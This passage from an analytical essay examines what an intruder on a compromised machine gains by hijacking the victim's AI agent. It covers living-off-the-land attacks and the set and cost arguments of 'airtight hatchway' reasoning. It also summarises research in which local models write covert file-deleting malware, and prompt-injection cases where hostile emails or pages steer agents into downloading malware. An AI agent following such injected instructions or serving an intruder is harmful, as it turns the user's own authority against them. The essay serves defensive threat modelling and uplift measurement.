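# What attackers gain from hijacking an AI agent on a machine they already control

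## The situation: an intruder, a compromised machine and an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, running commands or calling online services. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and office workers use them to sort mail, file expenses and search shared drives. Many of these agents run on ordinary work computers. An attacker who breaks into such a computer may find an agent already installed and logged in, and may try to hijack it, which means making it work for the attacker instead of its owner. The benefit to the attacker isn't obvious, because somebody who can run code on a machine can already open its files and start its programs without an agent.

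### After the break-in

A break-in usually gives the attacker host access, which is the ability to run code on one machine with the rights of one user account. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026), a study of language models built into web browsers, starts from a typical case in which the attacker has got in as an ordinary user, for example through a phishing message. That account is the attacker's foothold, the part of the system the attacker controls at that moment. It gives the attacker access to the user's own documents, but not to other people's files, the machine's administrative functions or most of the company's servers.

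The first machine an attacker compromises is seldom their final target. The post-compromise stage covers everything an intruder does after getting in. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a widely used catalogue of intruders' methods called ATT&CK, and most of its categories concern this stage.

Discovery comes early, since the intruder often does not know whose computer this is or what it connects to. MITRE's list of what intruders look for includes the accounts on the machine and which of them have elevated rights, the security software, the shared drives, and the other machines within reach. It also includes browser bookmarks, which can reveal the names of internal servers. The intruder also hunts for passwords and other logon details, which IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* defines as credential access. Working credentials allow lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine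 or account to others. Then the intruder gathers valuable data (collection) and gets it out (exfiltration). Some attackers finish by destroying data or encrypting it for ransom.

The steps have no strict order. For example, an intruder may find a password in an old file, use it to log in to a second machine, and start discovery again there. This can also make the work slow, because a script can quickly list every file on a disk, but somebody has to decide which files matter and what to try next.

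### Living off the land

Intruders do much of this work with legitimate tools already present on the victim's machine, a practice known as living off the land. According to guidance that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote with agencies from four other countries (CISA, 2024), this activity looks like routine administration, leaves few of the traces that security products search for, and saves attackers the expense of building tools. CISA's own testers, who attack organisations to find their weaknesses, have shown that an intruder could take over a whole network this way with almost no investment in tools.

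Living off the land is common. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that six in ten of its detections in 2023 pointed to this practice rather than to traditional malware. The paper also cites the Russian group Sandworm, which in 2022 used a Ukrainian substation's control tools to trip its circuit breakers and cause a power cut.

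These tools differ in what they give an intruder. PowerShell, the command tool that comes with Windows, ordinarily runs with the rights of whoever starts it, so it makes an intruder's work easier without expanding what they are allowed to do. CISA points out that remote-management software needs high privileges and can run commands on every client machine in a network, including the servers that control logins, so an intruder who takes it over can do more than before. An AI agent could resemble either kind of tool, depending on how its owner has set it up.

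### What an agent consists of and whose rights it has

An agent works in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task or needs an answer from a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four components. The model does the reasoning. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. The tools are the services and applications the agent can use, like email or expense software. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach.

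Other writers use "harness" more broadly. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) applies the word to all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps its state and produces effects outside itself. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, also includes credentials, approval rules and network reach. The broad sense suits a security question better because it separates skill, which the model supplies, from authority, which comes from everything around the model. Authority here means what a program or account has permission to do. Matsuoka concludes that an agent without permission to change protected data cannot delete it, however badly the model behaves.

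An agent's parts can be in different places. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the harness can run commands and open files on the user's own computer while the model runs on the company's servers. The mailbox or code repository that an agent works on may be stored elsewhere, and the agent needs a secret key or token, which works like a password, to reach it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that attackers can steal these keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or protect them badly.

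An AI agent often runs with the same rights as its user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in manual mode asks the user before its file tools touch anything outside the folder where it started, but a command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. To have the operating system enforce a tighter limit, the user has to turn on a sandbox, which closes off part of the machine.

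Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a different design, a Windows preview in which each agent gets its own account, with access to a handful of common folders and only limited access to the rest of the user's files. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could enable it. One of its design principles is that an agent should never have more permissions than the user who starts it. An intruder who already controls that user's account would have less access through the agent than through the account itself.

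An agent can also have access that an intruder would not get from the user's machine alone. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, it works inside an isolated virtual machine, and the user's credentials for GitHub, a service that stores program code, stay encrypted on Anthropic's servers. The agent can therefore use a login that need not be stored on the user's laptop. Some organisations also give agents broad authority. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical case of a purchasing agent whose permissions nobody reviews after the first day. The agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, a combination few employees would have from one account.

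### Hijacking and its neighbours

Reports on AI in intrusions often treat four activities as one. The activities differ in who supplies the model, who supplies the software around it and whose permissions the actions use.

| Activity | Model | Surrounding software | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking the victim's agent | Victim's | Victim's | The agent's |
| Driving a model found on the machine | Victim's | Attacker's | The foothold's |
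| Bringing an agent from outside | Attacker's | Attacker's | The foothold's |
| Stealing the files an agent leaves behind | None | None | Those of the stolen keys |

Only hijacking is directly relevant to what an intruder gains from the victim's agent. It has happened in real attacks, most clearly in the 2025 attack on users of the programming tool Nx. But much of the research concerns the other activities.

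Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory demonstrated an attack that uses a language model already on the machine. They propose that models running on people's own computers will become another tool for intruders who live off the land. In the demonstration, the attacker already holds a user's account and wants to avoid both known malware and the system tools that defenders watch. The attacker's script looks for models on the machine and picks the most capable. The script describes the functions it needs but doesn't include their code. The model, a small one from Google's Gemma 3 family, writes the code, and the script checks the syntax and runs the result. The finished program covertly deletes files from a dataset meant for training another model, and it restarts whenever the machine does.

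The attack uses no outside service. An earlier demonstration, a program for recording keystrokes, had ChatGPT write some of its functions and so depended on a connection that defenders could block. Oesch and colleagues call their result preliminary, and they report no success rate and no comparison with ordinary malware. The script's tasks are also routine. The attacker could have written the code for finding files, deleting them and launching at startup beforehand, but using the model means that the telltale code does not exist until the script runs. The attacker also has to use whatever model is on the machine, and that model may refuse harmful requests. Oesch and colleagues therefore rank machines by exposure, from those with no local model, which are immune to this method, to those with "uncensored" models, which have had their safety training removed.

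Fleshman and Lucas applied the idea to models that vendors install on their own initiative, using Gemini Nano, the small model that Google supplies with its Chrome browser. In a simulated operation, the model read a password from a picture of a desk, used it to open an encrypted archive and identified which of five files held a private key. The researchers' own software supplied the goal, the tools and the access. The model contributed some judgement about what the files contained but gave the intruder no new permissions.

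An attacker can also bring their own language model instead of hijacking the victim's agent. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) concerns remote-access malware, which lets an attacker operate a machine from afar, powered by a small language model. According to *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026), earlier studies of AI-assisted malware generally assumed that the model ran in a cloud service, on a powerful local server or in some other outside system. An attacker may prefer their own model to the victim's agent because they choose it and know how it behaves, and the victim cannot switch it off.

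An intruder can steal an agent's files without using its model, and can use a copied key without the agent. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* warns that agents often keep keys on the machine, and that OpenClaw, an agent people run on their own computers, adds to the risk when it stores its memory and working notes as plain text. This is a security vendor's view, but Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) raises much the same concern, saying that the software has limited built-in security controls and acts with whatever credentials it has received. Microsoft adds that an attacker may alter the agent's stored memory. This is closer to hijacking than theft, because the altered memory can change what the agent does later.

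These neighbouring cases are useful because a hijacked agent gives the attacker both a model and a set of permissions. Experiments with a model found on the machine show how useful the model is when it brings no new permissions, and a stolen key shows how useful the permissions are without the model. An agent from outside is the alternative the attacker could have used.

### The agent as a way in

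In most published attacks on agents, by contrast, the attacker has no access to the machine and wants to gain it. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read, hoping it will follow them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of phishing emails that cause an email-reading agent to download malware.

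*Cuckoo Attack* (2025) is one such study. Its attacker wants lasting control of a programmer's workstation, has no physical or privileged access to it, and relies on the programmer's agent to fetch material from the internet. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) explicitly excludes direct host access from its scope. But it assumes the agent is already compromised and examines what the agent can then do to its own stored state, so part of it applies to an intruder already on the machine, although its starting point does not.

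For an attacker outside the machine, anything the agent does is a gain, but an intruder who already has host access gains only what the agent adds to what they can already do, which may be nothing. Success rates for prompt injection are not enough to measure that gain, because an intruder who controls the user's account may be able to instruct the agent directly, as the user does.

The term "living off the land" makes the two situations easy to confuse. CISA uses it for intruders who are already in a victim's system and use that system for their attack. *A Whole New World* (2025), on websites that show agents a different page from the one people see, calls its attack a new form of living off the land because the victim's trusted agent becomes the tool. That describes the tool fairly, but the attacker in that study is outside the system, waiting for an agent to visit.

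### What changes because the agent is there

In ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’*, Zeki Turedi, CrowdStrike's field chief technology officer for Europe, argues that losing control of an agent is worse than losing control of PowerShell, because organisations give agents "the full privilege of the human user" and agents reach further across a company's systems. CrowdStrike reports that attackers have abused legitimate AI tools at dozens of organisations to generate malicious commands and steal sensitive data.

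Of Turedi's two reasons, the user's full privilege matters less once an intruder is inside, because an intruder on that user's account already has all or nearly all of it. Longer reach would be a real gain if the agent can get to places the account cannot. In that case, the agent may serve as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. CrowdStrike's count, as ITPro reports it, does not show which reason matters more, because it covers chatbots and assistants together and does not separate what the AI tool added from what the attackers could have done anyway.

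The useful way to see what an agent adds is to compare two intrusions that are identical up to the moment of entry, on machines that differ only in that one has an agent. The agent might have authority the intruder lacks. It might also let a less skilled intruder succeed, speed up the work, adapt to surprises or find documents by their meaning. But using the agent also has drawbacks, including that it may refuse requests and may keep records of its own activity.

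## The argument that hijacking the agent adds nothing

If an agent can only do what an intruder can already do from the user's account, hijacking it looks pointless. Software companies have long applied this reasoning to other programs when deciding which reports of security flaws to accept.

### The airtight hatchway

Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows at Microsoft for more than 30 years, writes a blog series about reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws. Its title, "It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway", comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a character locked in an airlock has an escape plan that would only work from outside it. The reported attacks likewise only work for somebody who has already got in.

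Someone reported to Microsoft that creating a file with a certain name in a certain folder would later disable the machine until it was restarted. This was true, and Microsoft agreed to fix it. But Raymond Chen (2013) points out in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* that only administrators can write to that folder, and an administrator who wants to stop the machine can shut it down. Chen compares the report to a complaint that someone could shut down a power plant by throwing all the auxiliary switches on the master control panel. Only people with security clearance can enter the control room, and they could just press the emergency shutdown button.

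These reports keep coming. In July 2026, Chen (2026) discussed a report that an attacker could turn off two security features by changing Windows settings, which only an administrator can do. He compared this to calling a lock insecure because the door opens from the inside, then noticed that he had already written about much the same case in an earlier entry.

A useful test is to remove the supposedly faulty component and see whether the attack still works. Chen applied it in a December 2010 entry on Microsoft's blog to a report that blamed a Windows function for running harmful code that the attacker's own program had handed to it. Chen deleted the function from the example and had the program run the code directly, and the result was the same. In Microsoft's *Reporting on what you could do*, Chen writes that using the unnecessary component only adds "style points" to an attack.

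Most of these cases involve administrators, but the same reasoning applies to an agent, which usually runs with an ordinary user's rights. Two of Chen's 2023 entries cover reading a user's saved passwords and attacking a user by changing that user's files, and both attacks first require control of the user's account. If an intruder has the agent open a document that the account can already open, the agent fails the removal test as the Windows function does.

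### The argument as a relation between sets

Let F be the set of actions that the intruder's foothold allows, and let A be the set of actions that the agent can take. An intruder who hijacks the agent can use any action in either set, which is the union F ∪ A. If the foothold already allows everything the agent can do, then A is a subset of F, and the union is just F again:

A ⊆ F implies F ∪ A = F

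An outcome, such as a stolen database or an encrypted disk, results from a sequence of actions. R(F) is the set of outcomes that some sequence of actions in F can bring about. Since F ∪ A = F, it follows that R(F ∪ A) = R(F), so the hijack makes no new outcome reachable. This holds however capable the model is. The model may pick a better sequence than the intruder would have, but the intruder could have carried out that sequence too.

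The argument is strongest when F includes everything the intruder can reach in several steps, not only what the account can do at the moment of entry. *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, by Microsoft's Edge team, explains that desktop operating systems only loosely separate one user's programs from each other. An intruder on the account can therefore get at the passwords the browser stores, even though the browser encrypts them. The same may be true of an agent's keys. If the intruder can copy a key from the machine and use it elsewhere, F already includes everything the key permits, and the intruder doesn't need to go through the agent.

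If A contains even one action outside F, the conclusion no longer follows. The extra action may not matter if the intruder can get the same result another way, but it can also combine with the intruder's existing access. Suppose the intruder can read a supplier's invoices but can't make payments, while the agent can make payments but can't read the invoices. By hijacking the agent, the intruder can use the invoice details to commit a convincing payment fraud that wouldn't be possible with either kind of access alone.

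### How Chrome's developers apply the principle

Google builds its Chrome browser on Chromium, an open-source project. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* does not count an attack as a flaw in the browser if the attacker has logged in as the user or can run software with the user's privileges. Such an attacker can alter the browser's program files, change its settings, read all the user's data and email it elsewhere, and Chromium's developers argue that no application can defend against that. They treat infected machines the same way, because malicious code running under a user's account "can do anything you can do".

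Chromium's security FAQ for browser extensions applies the rule to malware that runs outside the browser and installs a malicious extension. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI agents that look for flaws in the code, excludes attacks that need administrator access, physical access or files planted on the machine in advance, as well as missing layers of protection. It does not count any of these as security bugs, "regardless of how easy they are to trigger".

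The exceptions show that the rule depends on authority as well as on where the attacker is. If an attacker on the machine can use part of Chrome, such as its updater, to gain higher privileges, Chromium may accept that as a vulnerability. An employee's way around an employer's browser policy is not usually a security flaw, but it may be one on ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, because the browser there is more closely tied to the system and can give stronger guarantees.

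Chromium's developers make a similar distinction for Chrome's AI features. They trust whatever the person using the browser types, and they don't regard the model's guardrails as a security boundary, a barrier that developers commit to stopping unauthorised parties from crossing. But they may treat it as a security issue if instructions in a web page cause an AI feature to leak information or take unintended actions. A web page gains authority by hijacking the feature because it has no right to act for the user, whereas an intruder typing into the feature from the user's own account gains none.

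A recent decision by Google follows this policy. Fleshman and Lucas, whose study used the small language model built into Chrome, found two ways for software on the machine to bypass a check meant to ensure that a person's action starts the model's download. Fleshman reported them on 10 November 2026, and Google marked the report "Won't Fix". Google has not made the report public, so the only account of the decision comes from the researchers, who consider it consistent with Chrome's exclusion of attackers already running as the user. *Security Shepherd*, a guide for the Chromium staff who sort incoming reports, tells them to use that label for invalid reports, including those about local attacks. The label therefore means that the behaviour isn't a vulnerability under Chromium's rules, not that it is harmless.

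This was an easy case for the argument because the model had no permissions of its own, so A could not contain anything outside F. The answer might have been different for an agent with its own logins.

### What the argument leaves open

Chen's reasoning works well for deciding what a software company should treat as a flaw. A company can promise to defend only certain security boundaries, and if an attacker has already crossed one, the company can't sensibly blame a program behind it. In a January 2010 post on Microsoft's blog, Chen described the common mistake as building an insecure system, assembling an attack on it and then blaming one of the attack's components.

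The argument does not show how likely an attack is, how long it takes or what it costs. Someone who reported a flaw to Microsoft defended the report by saying that administrator rights are trivial to get and that nearly all malware gets them early on. Chen replied that this made no difference, because an administrator could switch off any defence the program had. His reply is sound if the question is whether the program has a flaw, but a company estimating how many intrusions to expect would want to know whether getting those rights takes minutes or weeks.

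Browser makers also try to make theft harder for attackers whom their threat models exclude. Microsoft's Edge team describes its encryption of stored passwords as a "deterrent" and not a hard security boundary, and says it is investing substantially in better protection. Fleshman and Lucas recall that Google restricted one of Chrome's developer features in 2025, after malware already running on victims' machines had used it to copy cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Google had no duty to act under the threat model, but it decided that making the theft harder was worth the effort.

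Fleshman and Lucas also argue that the exclusion gives attackers a reason to use Chrome, since problems that researchers report may never get fixed. This argument has some merit, but the 2025 change shows that attackers can't rely on such problems staying unfixed. The objection would also apply to PowerShell and every other legitimate tool that an intruder can run with the user's rights.

Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) offers a way to separate the question of which attacks are possible from the question of how expensive they are. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the possible ways of reaching it below. In one example, the goal is to open a safe. Schneier marks each branch as possible or impossible, which leaves two attacks, cutting the safe open or bribing its owner for the combination. An analyst can also mark the branches as easy or difficult, or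 as expensive or inexpensive. If an agent has no authority that the intruder lacks, hijacking it doesn't change which branches are possible, but it may make some expensive branches cheap.

An agent with no extra authority may still help an intruder who has limited money or time. Write R(F, b) for the outcomes an intruder can reach from F using no more than b, where b could be money or the hours before someone notices the break-in. The set argument shows that such an agent adds nothing when b is unlimited, but it doesn't show this when b is limited, because the agent may do the same work with less money or time. Suppose an intruder wants one contract hidden among 20,000 files, which would take a person six weeks to read, and the company's security staff will discover the break-in after one week. The contract is in R(F) with or without the agent. But if the agent can search the files in a day,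 the intruder can get the contract in time only by using it.

The assumption that the intruder already has the agent's authority can also be false, for example when the agent uses a login stored on a company's servers that the intruder can't copy. Chen rejects these reports because he says the attacker gains no privilege, so in that case his reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. The argument therefore has to be checked against each agent's permissions.

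### "One of cost, not capability"

In May 2026 the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion in which an AI agent did the work after the break-in. The attacker had brought the agent, so this wasn't a hijacking. Michael Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, says the intrusion signals that attackers are replacing "their scripts with AI", rather than being replaced by it, and calls the shift "one of cost, not capability". An attacker using scripts has to put engineering time into each new kind of target, whereas one using an agent pays for inference, the computing needed to run the model. Clark expects attacks of this complexity to become cheaper and therefore more common.

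Someone who accepts Chen's argument can agree completely with Clark's remark, since "not capability" is what the argument concludes. Someone who worries about hijacked agents can agree too, because reducing the effort an intrusion takes can change how many take place. Both use "capability" to mean what anybody with that access could do, given enough skill and time. They disagree about whether a change that doesn't affect capability deserves much attention.

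Sysdig's researchers clearly think that it does. In another article on an AI-driven attack, the company writes that the target's exposure was not new, but that the cost of exploiting it had fallen to roughly the price of the tokens, the units of text AI companies use to charge for their models. Crystal Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, argues that running a ransomware operation used to take niche skills and now depends only on the cost of running an agent. The main evidence is one operation, in which an agent encrypted more than 1,300 configuration entries on a victim's server. This shows that such an attack is possible, but not that ransomware in general has become cheap. Sysdig also sells tools for detecting intrusions, so it benefits if the threat looks large.

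Hijacking could lower the attacker's cost further, since the victim would pay for the model. Morin describes an attacker who built an offensive tool on a model running on someone else's unprotected server, at no cost to the attacker. She also cites estimates that victims of stolen access to commercial models could face bills of up to $46,000 a day. These attackers took computing power, not a working agent with its tools, but hijacking an agent would save money in a similar way. The saving might be very small for a short intrusion.

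### Cheaper crime before AI

The history of cybercrime gives the best reason to take costs seriously. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how cybercrime grew from a pursuit of a few skilled people into something like an industry. In the 1980s and early 1990s, small groups of enthusiasts built their own tools and broke into corporate and government networks. Later, newcomers used tools that others had written, often without understanding them. Because the tools were hard to use, people began selling help with them, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to offer the whole thing as a service. Some groups specialised in breaking in and others in renting out networks of infected machines, and badly paid workers with almost no technical skill could run parts of the operation.

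Very little of this growth came from inventing new attacks. According to Hughes and colleagues, the criminal underground rarely discovers new kinds of vulnerability and is much better at packaging and adapting what others have found. So changes in cost, with few changes in what was possible, turned a small number of break-ins into an industry. Ignoring cost because of Chen's argument would have meant ignoring most of that growth.

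The same research also supports the opposing case. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning over 15 years. They found that unskilled users got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, which other criminals sell or give away once they become less effective. If a free script already copies a browser's saved passwords in seconds, using an agent gains the attacker nothing and adds the risk that the agent refuses or makes a mistake. One forum user complained that another was wasting a lot of computing power on "a relatively simple task". The researchers also found no notable discussion of turning victims' language models against them.

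Their main data end in January 2026. After that, they saw forum users adopt Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, but mostly for the ordinary programming that any online business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it without expertise. Many people finished a project with AI but then couldn't make money from it.

This evidence is strong for the low-level criminals who use such forums but much weaker for spies and professional gangs, whom the study does not cover. Scripts also save labor only when the work is the same on every machine, and someone still has to decide which files matter. Hijacking an agent should therefore save attackers almost nothing in routine theft, but more when someone would otherwise have to read the victim's files.

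How much such a saving increases crime depends on the other costs. Hughes and colleagues identify administration, customer management and cashing out (turning the proceeds into usable money) as major obstacles to expanding a criminal business. Suppose an intrusion costs a gang $1,000, of which $100 goes on exploring the victim's machine. An agent that made the exploration free would cut the total by a tenth. A spy who wants one document has nothing to cash out, so exploration could be most of the cost, and the same agent would save a much larger share of it.

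## How the gain can be measured

How much a hijacked agent is worth to a gang or a spy depends on what they would have done without it.

### A definition of uplift

Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's results over the best alternative, which researchers call the baseline. Let p(H) be the attacker's chance of reaching a goal with the hijacked agent and p(B) the chance with the best alternative, both from the same foothold. Then

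U = p(H) − p(B)

An attacker who would succeed 30% of the time with the agent and 25% without it has an uplift of five percentage points.

Both chances have to refer to the same goal and deadline, and the measured gain also depends on how success is defined. If success means getting a document out before security staff expel the intruder, p(H) already includes the agent's drawbacks, since its refusals waste time and its records may lead to earlier discovery. If success only means copying the document, the measure omits those drawbacks and makes the agent look more useful than it is.

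An attacker may gain time, money or skill even when U is close to zero, so each needs its own measure:

- **Time:** the typical time to reach the goal with the baseline, divided by the typical time with the agent. A result of 2 means the agent halves the time.
- **Cost:** the expected cost per success, which is c/p if one attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and the attacker can keep trying under the same conditions. The saving is c(B)/p(B) − c(H)/p(H).
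- **Skill:** the lowest level of skill at which the chance of success reaches a fixed mark, such as 50%. The gain is how far that level falls when the attacker has the agent.

The time an agent saves is easy to measure wrongly, because many tests time only the people who finish. Suppose two out of ten people finish a task without an agent, in two hours each. With the ag, the same two take one hour each, and four others who would have failed finish in six hours each. The average time among finishers rises from 2 hours to 4.3, although the agent helped everyone whose result changed. A fair comparison must include the people who ran out of time.

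### Why the baseline decides the answer

An intruder without the victim's agent might use ordinary scripts, bring their own AI model, or get help from an expert. The table gives invented chances of success for two goals.

| Attacker's method | Finding one contract among 20,000 files | Making a payment through an account only the agent can use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scripts | 20% | 2% |
| Own outside model | 52% | 5% |
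| Expert help | 60% | 10% |
| Hijacked agent | 55% | 50% |

For the contract, the hijacked agent beats the attacker's own model by only 3 points and does worse than the expert. Its 35-point lead over scripts, taken alone, would make the threat look serious. For the payment, the agent beats scripts by 48 points and the attacker's own model by 45, because that model can read and plan but has no access to the account.

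The gain over scripts has two parts:

p(H) − p(scripts) = [p(H) − p(own model)] + [p(own model) − p(scripts)]

In the contract case, 3 of the 35 points come from the hijack. The other 32 come from using AI at all, and the attacker could have had them without touching the victim's agent. If a study compared a hijacked agent with scripts alone, all 35 points would appear to come from the hijack.

Measuring the gain by cost can lead to a different conclusion from the same figures. Suppose, again with invented amounts, that an attempt costs $100 with the attacker's own model and $80 with the victim's agent. The expected cost per stolen contract is then about $192 with the attacker's model and $145 with the victim's agent. The hijack cuts the expected cost by about a quarter, although it hardly changes the chance of success.

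The right baseline also depends on the attacker. An intelligence service with experts on staff gains nothing from the agent in the contract case. For a beginner who knows no experts, the right baseline is an outside model. If the victim's network blocks outside AI services, scripts may be the best alternative left.

Outside models have recently become a much stronger baseline. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 publicly available agents could solve hacking exercises that had defeated most people using 2025 chatbots. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of security task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help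 Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, so an uplift figure measured against last year's outside models may already be far too high.

### Trials with people

A randomised trial randomly assigns people to work with or without a tool, so that differences in skill and motivation tend to even out. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people in different skill tiers attempted attacks made up of several linked steps. Half had access to leading AI models, while the rest worked without AI. Most of the differences in success between the two groups were not statistically significant.

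This design can show that AI caused an improvement, which few other methods can. But the control group in the RAND trial had no AI, so the trial measured the gain from AI in general. A trial of hijacking would need at least three groups starting from the same foothold, one with scripts, one with an outside model and one with the victim's agent. The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Almost nobody in the RAND trial completed the harder attacks with or without AI, and a task that everyone fails can't show whether a tool makes success more likely.

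Comparisons without random assignment are easier to run, but their results are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. Teams chose whether to register with agents, and those that did may have been better to begin with. The article nonetheless describes the results as possibly the largest controlled dataset of its kind.

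*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice for almost a year and compared the results that person got with an AI tool on five challenges to those of 29 contestants from the previous year. A study of one person can describe in detail how someone learns to use the tool, but it can't separate the tool's effect from the person's talent.

### Why a small trial settles little

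Suppose that 20% of attackers succeed with the baseline and 35% with the agent. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.35 and p̄ is their average, 0.275. The values 1.96 and 0.84 follow from the 5% significance level and 80% power. The top of the fraction is about 3.10 and the bottom is 0.0225, so n is about 138 people per group, or 276 in all.

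Suppose a trial has only 40 people in each group, and 8 succeed with the baseline and 14 with the agent. These rates, 20% and 35%, match the true ones, yet the difference isn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 34. A trial of this size would miss a real 15-point improvement about two times in three. A finding of "no significant effect" would therefore be compatible with both a useless agent and a very useful one.

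The RAND trial had nearly 80 people in each group. Analyzed as one simple comparison, it had about a 56% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35%, and a smaller chance within any single skill tier. Trials concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have often been smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial with 8 participants that found no evidence of uplift, and a trial that divided 30 experts among three groups and found no significant uplift. With so few participants, neither result is strong evidence that the models gave no help.

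The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on the baseline. Detecting the 3-point gain over an outside model in the contract example would take more than 4,300 people in each group, compared with about 15 for the rise from 5% to 50% in the payment example. A small trial could therefore show whether an agent's extra authority matters, but researchers will probably never recruit enough people to measure a slight advantage in skill.

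### Practice networks and red teams

Researchers can run an AI agent through the same task hundreds of times without having to recruit people. They often use a cyber range, a network of virtual machines built for practice attacks. The agent can start on one machine in the range, like an intruder who already controls it, while the researchers record how far it gets.

To study hijacking, researchers could put a victim's agent in the range with realistic permissions and compare it with an outside agent running the same model from the same account. They could then remove the extra permissions from the victim's agent and repeat the test. If its advantage disappeared, it came from authority. This is close to Chen's removal test, applied to permissions.

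A range leaves out much of a real intrusion. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that ranges may contain no defenders. An agent that succeeds in an undefended network might set off an alarm in its first hour on a defended one. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want tests with active defenders, although they expect these to cost more and the results to depend on the defenders' skill. The Forum's report also warns that developers equip their test agents differently, which makes results hard to compare.

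A poor result can also mislead, because the agent may have run out of computing budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's advice to read every such result alongside the budget used. For hijacking, the test budget should match what an intruder could use before the victim noticed the bill or reached a usage limit.

In red-team exercises, testers attack an organisation's real systems with its permission. In one exercise, AISI assumed that an attacker could already run commands on a developer's virtual machine. It then set an AI agent the task of gaining wider permissions, reaching other researchers' data or stealing credentials. The testers worked in a separate copy of their research platform that held no real data, but they considered the findings equally valid for the live version.

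This kind of exercise suits the question of authority well because it tests the permissions an organisation has actually granted, including forgotten ones. One successful route shows that the attack is possible in that organisation, but not how often it would succeed in others, and a failure may only mean that the testers missed a route. AISI's testers brought their own attacking agent, so a red team studying hijacking would have to repeat the exercise through an agent that belongs to the target.

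### Real intrusions and expert estimates

Forensic investigators reconstruct an intrusion from evidence such as commands, network records and the agent's logs. This is the only method based on real attacks. After the 2025 attack on Nx users, for example, investigators could study the victims' own agents. Such evidence can show that an agent found a file or used a login. But investigators can't rerun the intrusion without the agent, so they can only guess p(B).

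Reported cases are also a biased sample. An intruder who is noisy or makes mistakes is more likely to appear in a report than one who leaves unnoticed, and an agent's part in an intrusion is easier to document than a script's if the agent keeps detailed logs. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and threat analysts build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. It would be more useful for studying hijacking if it also recorded whose agent the attacker used, what permissions the agent had and which other tools were present.

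Where direct evidence is missing, researchers can ask experts for numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyber risk, each of which breaks an attack into steps from MITRE's catalogue. Some of the estimates come from a Delphi study, a method in which experts give their figures separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The models consider AI's effect on the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm follows. In simplified form:

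Expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

If AI raised each of the four factors by a hypothetical 20%, expected harm would roughly double, because the factors multiply (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A trial that measured only the chance of success would detect the 20% increase in that factor and miss the increases in the other three.

Expert estimates can cover attackers whom researchers could not recruit for a trial, such as intelligence services, and experts have to state which step they think an agent improves. But the estimates are still judgements, and experts who have read the same few incident reports may agree closely and all be wrong. Experience with scripts is also a poor guide to agents whose abilities change within months.

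### Marginal risk

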